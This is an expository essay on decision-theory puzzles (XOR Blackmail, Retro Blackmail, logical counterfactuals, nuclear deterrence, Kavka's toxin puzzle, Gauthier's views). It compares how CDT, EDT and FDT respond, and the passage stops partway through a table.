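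Yudkowsky and Soares's definition does distinguish the two. They explicitly exclude problems like Newcomb's Revenge, where the predictor responds to what the agent would do in a different problem. The blackmailer instead responds to how the target would answer the letter she sends. But the definition has gaps. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The outcome depends only on the player's act, yet an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. They consider the game unfair but have no formal rule that excludes it.

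A reader of Schwarz's essay considers which predictors an agent is likely to meet, and argues that people constantly judge character to decide whom to trust, and that predictors who reward untrustworthy people are rare. Blackmail supports this point, because a blackmailer who would lose $1,000,000 by threatening a refuser has a motive to avoid refusers. It is hard to see why anyone would give people money for being willing to pay blackmail. Schwarz replies that real people also care about morality, integrity and reputation, so everyday cases may not have the simple payoffs that make CDT look bad. He allows that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he still thinks that a target who has received the letter should pay.

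## A letter that asks for money but threatens nothing

CDT and EDT agents both pay in Mechanical Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a letter that only an EDT agent would pay, in a case they call XOR Blackmail. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements is true.)

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the owner would pay if sent a letter asking for $1,000. Her predictions are always right. She sends the letter in only two cases: the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay. She explains this rule in the letter but doesn't reveal which case applies. Should an owner who receives the letter pay?

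The predictor didn't put the termites there and won't remove them, so paying prevents no harm. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, paying stops the program. Yudkowsky objects to calling the termite case "blackmail" because people don't normally use the word this way.

### The cost of each policy

Let t be the probability, before any letter arrives, that the house has termites. An owner who would pay receives the letter only if her house is free of them, and an owner who would refuse receives it only if her house is infested.

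| Owner's policy | House has termites (probability t) | No termites (probability 1 − t) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses $0 | t × $1,000,000 |

Termites cost the same on average under both policies, so the policy of paying costs (1 − t) × $1,000 more on average. If t is 1 per cent, the average cost is $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing.

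Imagine a town of 1,000 houses, ten of them infested. If every owner would pay, the predictor sends letters to the 990 owners of sound houses and collects $990,000. If every owner would refuse, she sends letters only to the ten owners of infested houses and collects nothing, and those owners get an accurate warning for free. The termites do $10 million of damage in both cases.

The original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, involves much larger sums. An AI system that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the termite predictor's rule to decide whether to ask for $100 million. A policy of refusing costs 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average.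 A policy of paying costs that amount plus 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million, 167 times as much.

### Why EDT pays and the others refuse

An EDT agent who has the letter considers how likely termites are if she pays and if she refuses. Since the letter is true, she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. She pays because paying is much better news.

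She would also pay a poor predictor. Suppose t is 1 per cent and the predictor is right only 55 per cent of the time, whether or not the house has termites. Once the letter has arrived, the chance of termites is about 0.82 per cent if the owner pays and 1.22 per cent if she refuses. The difference is worth about $4,000 to her, more than the price. Unlike the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, this predictor loses nothing by sending a letter to someone who won't pay.

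A CDT agent refuses because paying can't affect whether the house already has termites, so it would leave her $1,000 poorer however likely she thinks termites are. An FDT agent refuses because paying would change only the circumstances in which she receives a letter. If her decision procedure had a different output, the predictor would have made a different prediction, which could change whether the letter came, but the output has no effect on the termites.

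Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who has termites, has received the letter and has refused to pay. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, an FDT agent says the letter would never have come, while a CDT agent says it would still have come and she would have had termites and lost another $1,000. CDT gives the right advice here, but as in Mechanical Blackmail, it has to assume that a predictor who is never wrong has made a mistake.

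*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes the theories by the probabilities they use. For facts that an act doesn't influence, EDT uses their probability given the act, and CDT uses their probability regardless of the act. FDT works like CDT but counts a fact as influenced if it depends on the agent's decision procedure.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives the FDT calculation. It counts a payer's loss as $1,001,000 with termites and $1,000 without, which makes paying worse by $1,000 whatever t is. This slightly overstates the cost of paying, because a payer with termites never receives a letter and so keeps her $1,000. The corrected difference is (1 − t) × $1,000, as in the table, so refusing is still better unless the house is certain to have termites.

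### Before and after the letter

Before the predictor has done anything, an EDT agent also prefers to be a refuser. At that point, whether she would pay if she got a letter has no connection with whether she has termites, so she compares the two policies by their costs in the table. If t is 1 per cent, she would spend up to $990 on a binding commitment to refuse. But if she hasn't made one and the letter comes, she pays. EDT is therefore time-inconsistent here, unlike CDT, which prefers refusing at both times.

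The owner's evaluation reverses because the letter connects two facts that were unrelated before it came, whether she pays and whether she has termites. Similarly, if a friend truthfully says that exactly one of two fair coins landed heads, anyone who then learns that the first landed heads can infer that the second landed tails, although neither coin affected the other. With a real threat, the reversal happens because refusing means giving up the chance to avoid a harm, but here the owner gives up nothing by refusing, before or after the letter.

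A firm intention to refuse won't keep the EDT agent from paying either. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure that she will refuse. When the letter arrives, she becomes almost certain that she has termites. But she still believes that if she pays, she has no termites, so paying looks better to her.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

Evidentialists have a well-known answer to a similar objection, the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT seems to imply that people who would enjoy smoking should abstain, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that these people can notice their desire to smoke before deciding. The desire (the "tickle") is already evidence of the lesion, and acting on it adds no further evidence, so an EDT agent can smoke after all.

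Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence in the smoking case, which they consider too confused to be a useful test. They argue that it doesn't help in XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. The lesion in the smoking case affects the act through a desire that the agent can detect, whereas the letter in XOR Blackmail is true only if the prediction matches what she actually does. Given the letter, her final act still settles whether there are termites, however well she knows her desires.

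This answer is less secure when the predictor is fallible. A predictor who is right 55 per cent of the time may be relying on a rough sign, such as how anxious the owner is. An owner who can observe her own anxiety already knows what the predictor knew, so she learns nothing more about termites from her decision. Eells's defence would work against that predictor but not against one who foresees the act itself.

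Another proposed repair is Richard Jeffrey's ratification requirement, which says that an agent should choose only an act that still looks best on the assumption that she has decided on it. Paying passes this test, because an owner who is almost certain to pay believes her house is sound but still thinks that refusing would be a sign of termites. EDT recommends paying unless she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, in which case EDT can't evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, reply that EDT can't be the correct theory if it succeeds only after someone else has found the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

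Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics think both kinds of repair fail, but that Huttegger has more recently developed a theory of deliberation that reconciles the recommendations of EDT and CDT. To rescue EDT here, such a theory would have to handle evidence that depends on the final act and not just on what led up to it.

### Managing the news

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis criticized EDT for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". His example was Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent takes only the closed box because that would be good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the criticism is right but the example is poor, since FDT also recommends taking one box, but not because the act would be good news. XOR Blackmail is better evidence for Lewis's criticism, because CDT and FDT both recommend that the owner refuse, and paying $1,000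 gets her only good news.

Levinstein and Soares consider the case one that refutes EDT. They call the correlation between paying and having no termites spurious, because the infestation rate is the same however willing people are to pay. They acknowledge that some readers will feel tempted to pay.

Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case of their own, Torture, which they consider stronger because it needs no exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails, but first they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, green for heads or red for tails, and it matches the coin 90 per cent of the time. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He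 now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If he doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, the red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may be in the second round and seeing a light he rigged himself. To avoid a dispute about how memory loss affects belief, Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, so John never has the same experience twice. There, he is about 86.7 per cent confident that he faces torture if he pays and 90 per cent if he doesn't. Under EDT, he should pay, because he cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar. Yet the chance that the coin landed tails is 50 per cent for payers and non-payers alike, and the confidence levels differ only because payers see more red lights.

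The case also undermines a traditional argument for EDT. Evidentialists ask causal decision theorists why they end up poor in Newcomb's problem if they are so clever. But in Torture, EDT agents are tortured as often as anyone else and have less money. In XOR Blackmail, they get termites as often as anyone else and again have less money.

Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice in Torture. They reject such requirements partly because these sometimes rule out every available act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ratification doesn't help in XOR Blackmail. If they're right, that older case is harder for evidentialists than Torture in this respect.

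### What an evidentialist can reply

One reply is that paying is correct. Among owners who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The payers aren't deceiving themselves, since their houses really are free of termites. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, applies the charge of behaving like an ostrich only to theories that recommend manipulating beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful, and EDT doesn't recommend that.

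But this comparison doesn't show that paying helps. The predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested, so the two groups differed before anyone decided. Refusing does better in both of Greene's kinds of experiment. If the experimenter holds the letter and the termites fixed and varies the act, paying costs $1,000. If the experimenter varies the policy before the prediction, a policy of paying costs $990 more on average when t is 1 per cent. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, paying does better in the experiment on acts.

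Evidentialists can also point out that CDT goes wrong in some cases. Levinstein and Soares discuss one from Ahmed. Death tells a man in Damascus to expect him tomorrow. Death has already perfectly predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen that city. The man values his life at $1,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Without the coin he is certain to die, and with it he has an even chance of living, so under EDT he should buy it. CDT treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city seems to offer a 50 per cent chance of survival without the coin, and the coin isn't worth the dollar. This is a good reason not to switch from EDT to CDT, but it doesn't make paying in response to the letter any more sensible, and FDT gets both cases right.

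*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) suggests a way for an agent to reach more updateless conclusions without abandoning its decision theory. If the predictor simulates the owner, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. The simulated owner reads a letter whether or not the real house has termites, so reading one may not be evidence about termites. If it isn't, the chance of termites is t whether or not she pays, and an EDT agent refuses to pay.

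That result depends on how she reasons about her own position. One rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possibilities that contain more people in her situation. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation and t is 1 per cent. If she pays and has no termites, two versions of her read the letter, one simulated and one real. If she pays and has termites, only the simulated one reads it. The reverse holds if she refuses. Under this rule, the chance of termites is about 0.5 per cent if she pays and 2 per cent if she refuses, so EDT still recommends paying. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends this kind of updating, and some evidentialists accept it. As in Mechanical Blackmail, the suggestion applies only to a predictor who runs simulations.

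The most dependable way for an evidentialist to refuse is to become updateless and follow the policy that looked best before the letter came. This removes the conflict between what looks best before the letter and what looks best after it, however the predictor works. But an updateless evidentialist must also refuse to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, and so faces the objections that Schwarz and MacAskill raise against FDT.

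## A blackmailer who read the program first

An agent that expects blackmail might commit to refusing before any threat arrives. In Mechanical Blackmail, even CDT and EDT agents would pay to make this commitment if they could do so before the blackmailer's prediction. But a blackmailer may rely on information from before the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein explore this possibility in a case called Retro Blackmail, where a CDT agent knows that blackmail may be coming but turns down a chance to commit to refusing.

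### The order of events

This case differs from Counterfactual Blackmail only in its timing. The virus is the same, and the AI system must again pay $100 million or lose $150 million.

1. Programmers write the AI system's original source code and start the system.
2. The researcher gets hold of the original code.
3. The AI system, which knows the whole situation, has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay.
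4. The researcher predicts from the original code whether the system will pay, allowing for the chance it had to rewrite itself, and releases the virus only if confident of payment.
5. If the virus is out, the system pays or refuses.

The researcher never sees the rewritten program, so they have to make the prediction by working out what a copy of the original system would do if it had the same chance to rewrite itself.

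### Why a CDT agent declines the rewrite

The AI system's loss depends on its own decision at step 3 and on what the copy would decide.

| | The copy would accept the rewrite | The copy would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts | No virus, loses $0 | Virus, refuses, loses $150 million |
| The system declines | No virus, loses $0 | Virus, pays, loses $100 million |

A CDT agent treats the copy's decision as settled, because nothing it does at step 3 can cause the copy to decide differently. If the copy would accept, no virus comes and the rewrite makes no difference. If the copy would decline, the virus comes and the rewrite costs an extra $50 million. The rewrite can only hurt, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

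The agent might pay to avoid the rewrite. If it thinks the copy will decline with probability q, it expects the rewrite to cost q × $50 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, q could be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and the agent would then pay $49 million to keep its program unchanged. If q were one half, it would pay up to $25 million. An agent that spent $49 million this way and then met the researcher's demand would lose $149 million, almost as much as the virus would have cost it.

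Suppose instead that the agent treats the copy's decision as tied to its own. The copy has the same code and faces the same choice, so it will reach the same conclusion, which rules out the two outcomes where their decisions differ. The agent can accept and lose nothing, or decline and lose $100 million. It accepts, and the researcher, who can foresee this from the original code, never releases the virus.

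The CDT agent would make the same choice even if it could rewrite itself before step 2. The researcher would still obtain the original code, so the rewrite wouldn't affect the prediction.

### What a self-modifying CDT agent becomes

Soares and Fallenstein use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how far a CDT agent can improve itself. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose a CDT agent is going to play against an exact copy of itself. Whatever the chance that the copy cooperates, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so both defect and each gets 1.

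If the agent can rewrite itself before someone copies it, the copy will inherit the change. CDT then recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2. But if the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, CDT recommends no change, because a rewrite would affect only one of the two players.

More generally, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will become an agent that always takes the action CDT would have had it commit to at the time of the rewrite. Some writers call this agent "son-of-CDT". It resists blackmailers who gather their information after the rewrite, because the rewrite can still influence their predictions, but it keeps paying those who rely on earlier information. Anyone who has kept the original code can therefore exploit it. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't count on an intelligent system to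 repair its own faulty decision theory, since it would use that theory to judge the repairs.

### Burgess and Meacham on binding

Simon Burgess (2004) divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered her information, the agent can still influence what she puts in the closed box, and should commit to taking only that box. Once she has the information, the evidence favours taking both. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), Burgess adds that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a prize for sincerely intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they drink it.

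Burgess advises committing early, but in Retro Blackmail the agent can never commit early enough, because the researcher's information dates from the moment the agent came into existence. The agent is therefore in the second stage from the start.

Some decision theorists don't count losses like these against CDT. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss Eve, whom Satan offers infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another. Each slice is worth taking, but if she takes infinitely many she will have to leave Eden. They argue that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself to stop, not from her decision theory. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) uses "Binding Principle" for the general claim that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if only agents who can't bind themselves get it. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself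 has an extra option and so faces a different decision problem, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original one.

The Binding Principle wouldn't help CDT in Retro Blackmail anyway, because the agent can bind itself and chooses not to. Meacham describes a similar version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent who can bind herself still can't influence the prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. An EDT agent takes one box and usually gets the million. An EDT agent would also accept the rewrite in Retro Blackmail if it didn't yet know whether the virus was out, because accepting would be strong evidence that the copy would accept too.

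Meacham proposes cohesive decision theory, under which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, judging by the beliefs they started with. It requires no willpower or earlier commitment. The rule resembles updateless choice and has evidential and causal versions.

### Why choosing a policy is not enough

An agent using an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail, where its policy can still influence the researcher's prediction. In Retro Blackmail it pays, because it still treats the copy's behaviour as fixed, even though it compares policies without taking the virus into account. If the copy would refuse, both policies cost nothing, and if the copy would pay, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. The causal version of Meacham's rule has the same weakness, since even at the start, an agent believes it cannot influence a prediction made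 before its birth.

One remedy is to judge policies from an even earlier time, before the programmers wrote the code. An agent that follows the policy it would have wanted them to give it would refuse the researcher. This works when the agent and the predictor's model of it have a common origin, but fails for two programs that were written independently and happen to make decisions in the same way.

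Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the agent to consider logical connections as well as causal ones, as FDT does, so that when it imagines refusing, it imagines the copy refusing too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, which includes causal dependence but excludes mere correlation.

An evidential agent that chooses policies also refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, and it needs no theory of logical dependence to do so. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case where this approach may differ from one that uses such a theory. Very early in life, before you have ever thought about policies, you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether you die. But you already know the proof, so you can't choose a policy from an earlier state of ignorance, and evidential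 reasoning favours burning the money. The post leaves open which approach is right.

### Drawing the connections as a graph

The most direct way to define logical dependence is to extend the causal graphs that many CDT theorists use. In these graphs, nodes stand for events and arrows for causal influence. A CDT agent evaluates an act by setting the act's node directly and tracing the effects along the arrows. A logical graph would add a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that runs it, including the researcher's copy. Setting that node to "refuse" would change both the agent's reply and the prediction.

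Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, explain why nobody knows how to draw this graph in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if someone had translated it into another programming language or deliberately disguised it. The graph would also have to show partial connections, such as an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. It is even less clear how a change should spread to a program that never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, or to a blackmailer who uses a rough model of the agent.

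### Searching for proofs

The other attempt replaces the graph with a program that represents the whole environment, including the agent, and computes how well the agent does. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy P such that the standard axioms of arithmetic prove "if the agent's policy is P, this outcome follows", and it adopts the first such policy it finds.

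Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a simplified Retro Blackmail in which the agent can't rewrite itself. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with 0 and looks for a proof that paying leads to it. It finds none, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0, and finds one. If the agent's algorithm outputs "refuse", so does the researcher's copy of it, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. The procedure therefore refuses. It doesn't have to locate the copy in advance, because finding the proof identifies it.

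No computer could run the procedure in full, since it has to determine whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein can accept that, because they want a definition of the best policy, not a practical program. The more serious problems are that the procedure can't handle chance, because it needs outcomes to be certain, and that the proofs it needs may not exist if other agents are searching for proofs about it.

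An agent that uses the procedure can also give in to pressure. Suppose the agent and a human each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict the human's number and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The agent refuses the researcher's demand for $100 million, but it lets a human who can't predict it take nine tenths of the money.

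The procedure can also recommend the wrong option in a very simple case. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", and the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone uses the procedure to find the program's best option. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Medium". Since a false statement implies anything, arithmetic also proves "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If the search tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

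The procedure doesn't make this mistake when evaluating its own options. Roughly, a proof that it never picks a certain option would make that option look best, and the procedure would then pick it. So there can be no such proof unless another option really gives the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein still find the errors about other programs troubling, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what would have happened.

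### Work since 2015

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an informal research note, suggested several directions that its author thought had a high chance of basically solving the problem. Later writers still treat the problem as open.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT requires agents to reason from impossible suppositions less often than its critics think. "My decision algorithm outputs 'refuse'" is an impossible supposition only if the agent is certain which algorithm it runs. Most people aren't certain, so they can suppose that their algorithm, whatever it is, leads them to refuse. But an AI system that can read its own source code may be certain, and the agent in Retro Blackmail could well be too. For such agents, Kocurek points to existing theories of reasoning from impossible suppositions. He prefers one that treats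 the supposition as a shift in what the agent's words mean, which doesn't require impossible worlds. He grants that this theory is incomplete because it doesn't settle which shifts are reasonable.

*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the arrows in a logical graph. Statisticians can often infer causal arrows from how some facts make others more or less informative, and the post proposes doing the same for mathematical facts. The agent has to reason from a state in which it doesn't yet know those facts, so it must rewind its beliefs or somehow forget what it has worked out. If it has received a blackmail letter, it would also have to forget the letter, which depends on its choice. The author admits that one step of the method still relies on intuition.

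Researchers have also built logical dependence into formal models and programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an equilibrium for agents whose policies may be related, and mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. The definition relies on an agreed method for working out what would follow from a different choice. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and up to $10 in the closed one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is right with a set probability. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when that probability is above 55 per cent, and the agent consistently found the best policy. But the experimenters had given it a model of the world suited to Newcomb's problem, so it didn't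 have to discover that the prediction depended on its policy.

A rival approach keeps CDT and changes what the agent believes about itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines what happens if the agent thinks it may be a copy simulated by the predictor. Suppose the agent in Retro Blackmail thinks this and cares about the real system. If it is the copy, accepting the rewrite stops the researcher from releasing the virus and saves the real system at least $100 million. If it is the real system, accepting costs at most $50 million. Accepting is better whenever the chance of being the copy is above one third. The paper also considers the much less plausible idea that an agent should think this way even if the predictor runs no simulation.

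### Whether there is an answer to find

All these attempts assume there is a fact about what would follow if a program gave an output it doesn't give. MacAskill denies part of this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that no real fact settles whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If he is right, there may also be no real fact about which predictions depend on the agent's choice. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure their own questions are meaningful, and they note that by formal logic alone, all conclusions from a falsehood are equally valid.

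The objection has least force in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher has the agent's exact code. It has more force if the researcher reconstructed the program from memory with a few mistakes, and still more if the target is a human whom the blackmailer knows only by reputation. A defender of FDT can answer that assigning probabilities also takes judgement, and decision theorists of every kind accept that. CDT needs some judgement too. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, it requires a causal graph with a single node for the agent's action, and nobody has a general method for drawing one when the agent is made of millions of transistors.

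## Nuclear retaliation and Parfit's island

Someone who commits to a response before a threat arrives may later have to carry it out when it can do only harm. Philosophers argued about this problem long before FDT, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. A state can deter an attack by intending to retaliate, but once the missiles have landed, retaliating would kill millions of people and save nobody. In Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the target of a threat has this problem, rather than the threatener. A woman on a desert island has made herself into someone who ignores threats, and then she is threatened by someone who will kill her unless she hands over a coconut. In both cases it was rational to acquire the disposition, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also rational to act on it.

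### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

In the 1950s, many strategists accepted that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational. But they thought a serious threat of massive retaliation could be rational, because it would probably prevent one. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) calls this the classical policy of deterrence. Its best-known form is Mutual Assured Destruction, in which both sides make the threat.

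In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a Special Deterrent Situation, in which an agent needs to threaten a terrible harm, and mean it, to prevent a terrible and unjust attack. The threat will very probably work, and the expected benefits strongly favour making it. But if the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

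In *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991), the leader of a superpower cares only about minimizing the total harm to everyone. She would most like no attack, but if one comes, she would rather not retaliate, since that would only add to the dead. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) adds that the enemy can see her character, so she can't bluff, and that the two sides interact only once, so retaliating can't deter anyone later.

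The case conflicts with the familiar moral principle that it is wrong to intend an act that it would be wrong to perform. According to *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999), Kavka was the first to formulate this Wrongful Intentions Principle explicitly. In Kavka's deterrent situation, forming the intention seems right because it will probably save a great many lives, but acting on it would be monstrous.

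Kavka drew a further paradox, that a rational and morally good person in this situation would have a reason to become less moral or less rational. In the passage that Kroon quotes, Kavka claims that forming the intention to retaliate would be right "both morally and prudentially" and that some people could do it, but that rational and morally good people could not. They would see that retaliation was pointless slaughter, so they couldn't sincerely intend it. Only someone with a moral or rational blind spot could, so the blind spot would be worth having.

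Kroon disagrees with Kavka on this last point and argues that rational and good agents can form the intention even though carrying it out would be irrational and wrong. He concedes that the assumptions may not fit real deterrence, which may always have been riskier and less useful than strategists thought. The philosopher David Lewis denied that real deterrers ever had such intentions.

### The toxin puzzle

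The puzzle that Burgess compared with Newcomb's problem comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). It raises the same difficulty as deterrence, without the moral stakes. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will cause a day of pain but no lasting damage. In the version in Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009), a brain scanner checks your intention tonight and the money arrives tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

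Kavka argued that a rational person couldn't win the million. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. You know this tonight, and you can't intend to do something you expect to have no good reason to do.

Arranging to swallow the toxin would be much easier than intending to drink it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, imagines a contestant who spends the night strapped to a couch with a tube in his mouth, connected to a vial with a timed lock. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, a miserable night and a day's illness would be worth it for a million dollars. MacIntosh makes a similar point about deterrence. A leader who can't intend to retaliate may still have good reason to arm a doomsday machine that will retaliate automatically. When she arms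 it, she can weigh the small chance that it will go off against the larger chance of war without it. If she instead has to decide whether to retaliate by hand, the war has already started, so she can no longer reduce the chance of it.

Finkelstein reports that the philosophers of law Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn both hold that if it is legitimate to set a machine to carry out a threat, it is also legitimate to carry out the same threat by hand. Alexander accepts that a town could therefore use a machine gun against trespassers on the courthouse lawn if it gave them enough warning. Finkelstein objects that the machine removes the hardest part of the problem, because the threatener chooses only once, at the start. A person carrying out the threat by hand has to decide again after it has failed, and needs a reason to inflict the harm then.

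### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that a leader could rationally intend to retaliate and, if deterrence failed, rationally retaliate. He judged the intention by whether it maximised expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The test is easy to write in the notation of the threat game. Let a be the probability of an attack on a state that does not intend to retaliate, and b the probability of an attack on one that does. An attack costs the state L, and retaliating adds a further loss R. Forming the intention is better when

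b(L + R) < aL.

This has the same form as bsH < ad, the condition for a policy of refusing when the harm is certain to follow a refusal. In both cases the agent risks a larger loss in return for a smaller chance of loss.

Suppose that L is 100, R is 20, a is 10 per cent and b is 1 per cent. Without the intention to retaliate, the state expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10. With it, the state expects to lose 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. Even a much weaker deterrent would lower the expected loss, provided it reduced the chance of an attack by more than a sixth. But after an attack, the state loses 100 if it holds back and 120 if it retaliates.

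MacIntosh reconstructs the route from this calculation to retaliation. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Forming the intention maximises expected utility, so forming it is rational.
2. Nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational, as long as the situation is the one that the leader foresaw when she formed the intention.

Kavka accepts the second step but argues that, because retaliating would be irrational, a rational leader can't directly form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. To justify judging the act by the intention instead, Gauthier argues that people do better overall if they choose the best dispositions and then act on them. A leader who judges each act by its consequences can't deter anyone, because her enemy knows she won't retaliate after an attack.

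Lewis accepted that intending to retaliate could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require them. The intention itself protects the state, and if it works, no retaliation takes place. A supporter of the policy can regard retaliation as an unwelcome side effect and still call it irrational.

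Mark Vorobej raised a different objection in 1986, which applies even if the rationality of an act depends on the disposition behind it. Before an attack, the leader's best disposition is to retaliate, but afterwards it is to hold back, and she still has to decide whether to launch her missiles. On Gauthier's own theory, holding back then seems rational. The leader can foresee this, so she can't rationally intend to retaliate in the first place.

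Gauthier answered that she shouldn't choose a disposition again after the attack, because she had already allowed for the chance of failure in her original choice and a new calculation would count it twice. MacIntosh disagrees, because the original calculation weighed the harm of retaliating against the hope of deterring an attack, and that hope is gone once the attack has happened. On this view, it is best after the attack to be someone who reconsiders old dispositions, even though it may have been best beforehand to be someone who sticks to them.

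### Why Gauthier changed his mind

By 1994, Gauthier thought his defence of deterrence was mistaken, though he still held that a rational person would drink the toxin. He now distinguished threats from assurances, which are sincere statements that one will do something for another person.

His example of an assurance involves two farmers whose crops will be ready a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he expects help in return. If the first farmer thinks it would be irrational to return the help, he can't sincerely promise it, so he harvests alone.

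The two farmers also share a lane. The neighbour decides to stop helping with its upkeep, because he expects the first farmer to maintain it anyway. The first farmer threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the neighbour stops helping all the same, the first farmer can carry out the threat only by ruining his own access to the road.

Under the 1994 test, an agent should pay the $100 in Bomb. If keeping a commitment would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, the commitment has proved foolish and he should do whatever is now best. Otherwise he should keep it, even if breaking it would leave him better off.

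| Commitment | Result if the agent had made none | Result of carrying it out | What the test recommends |
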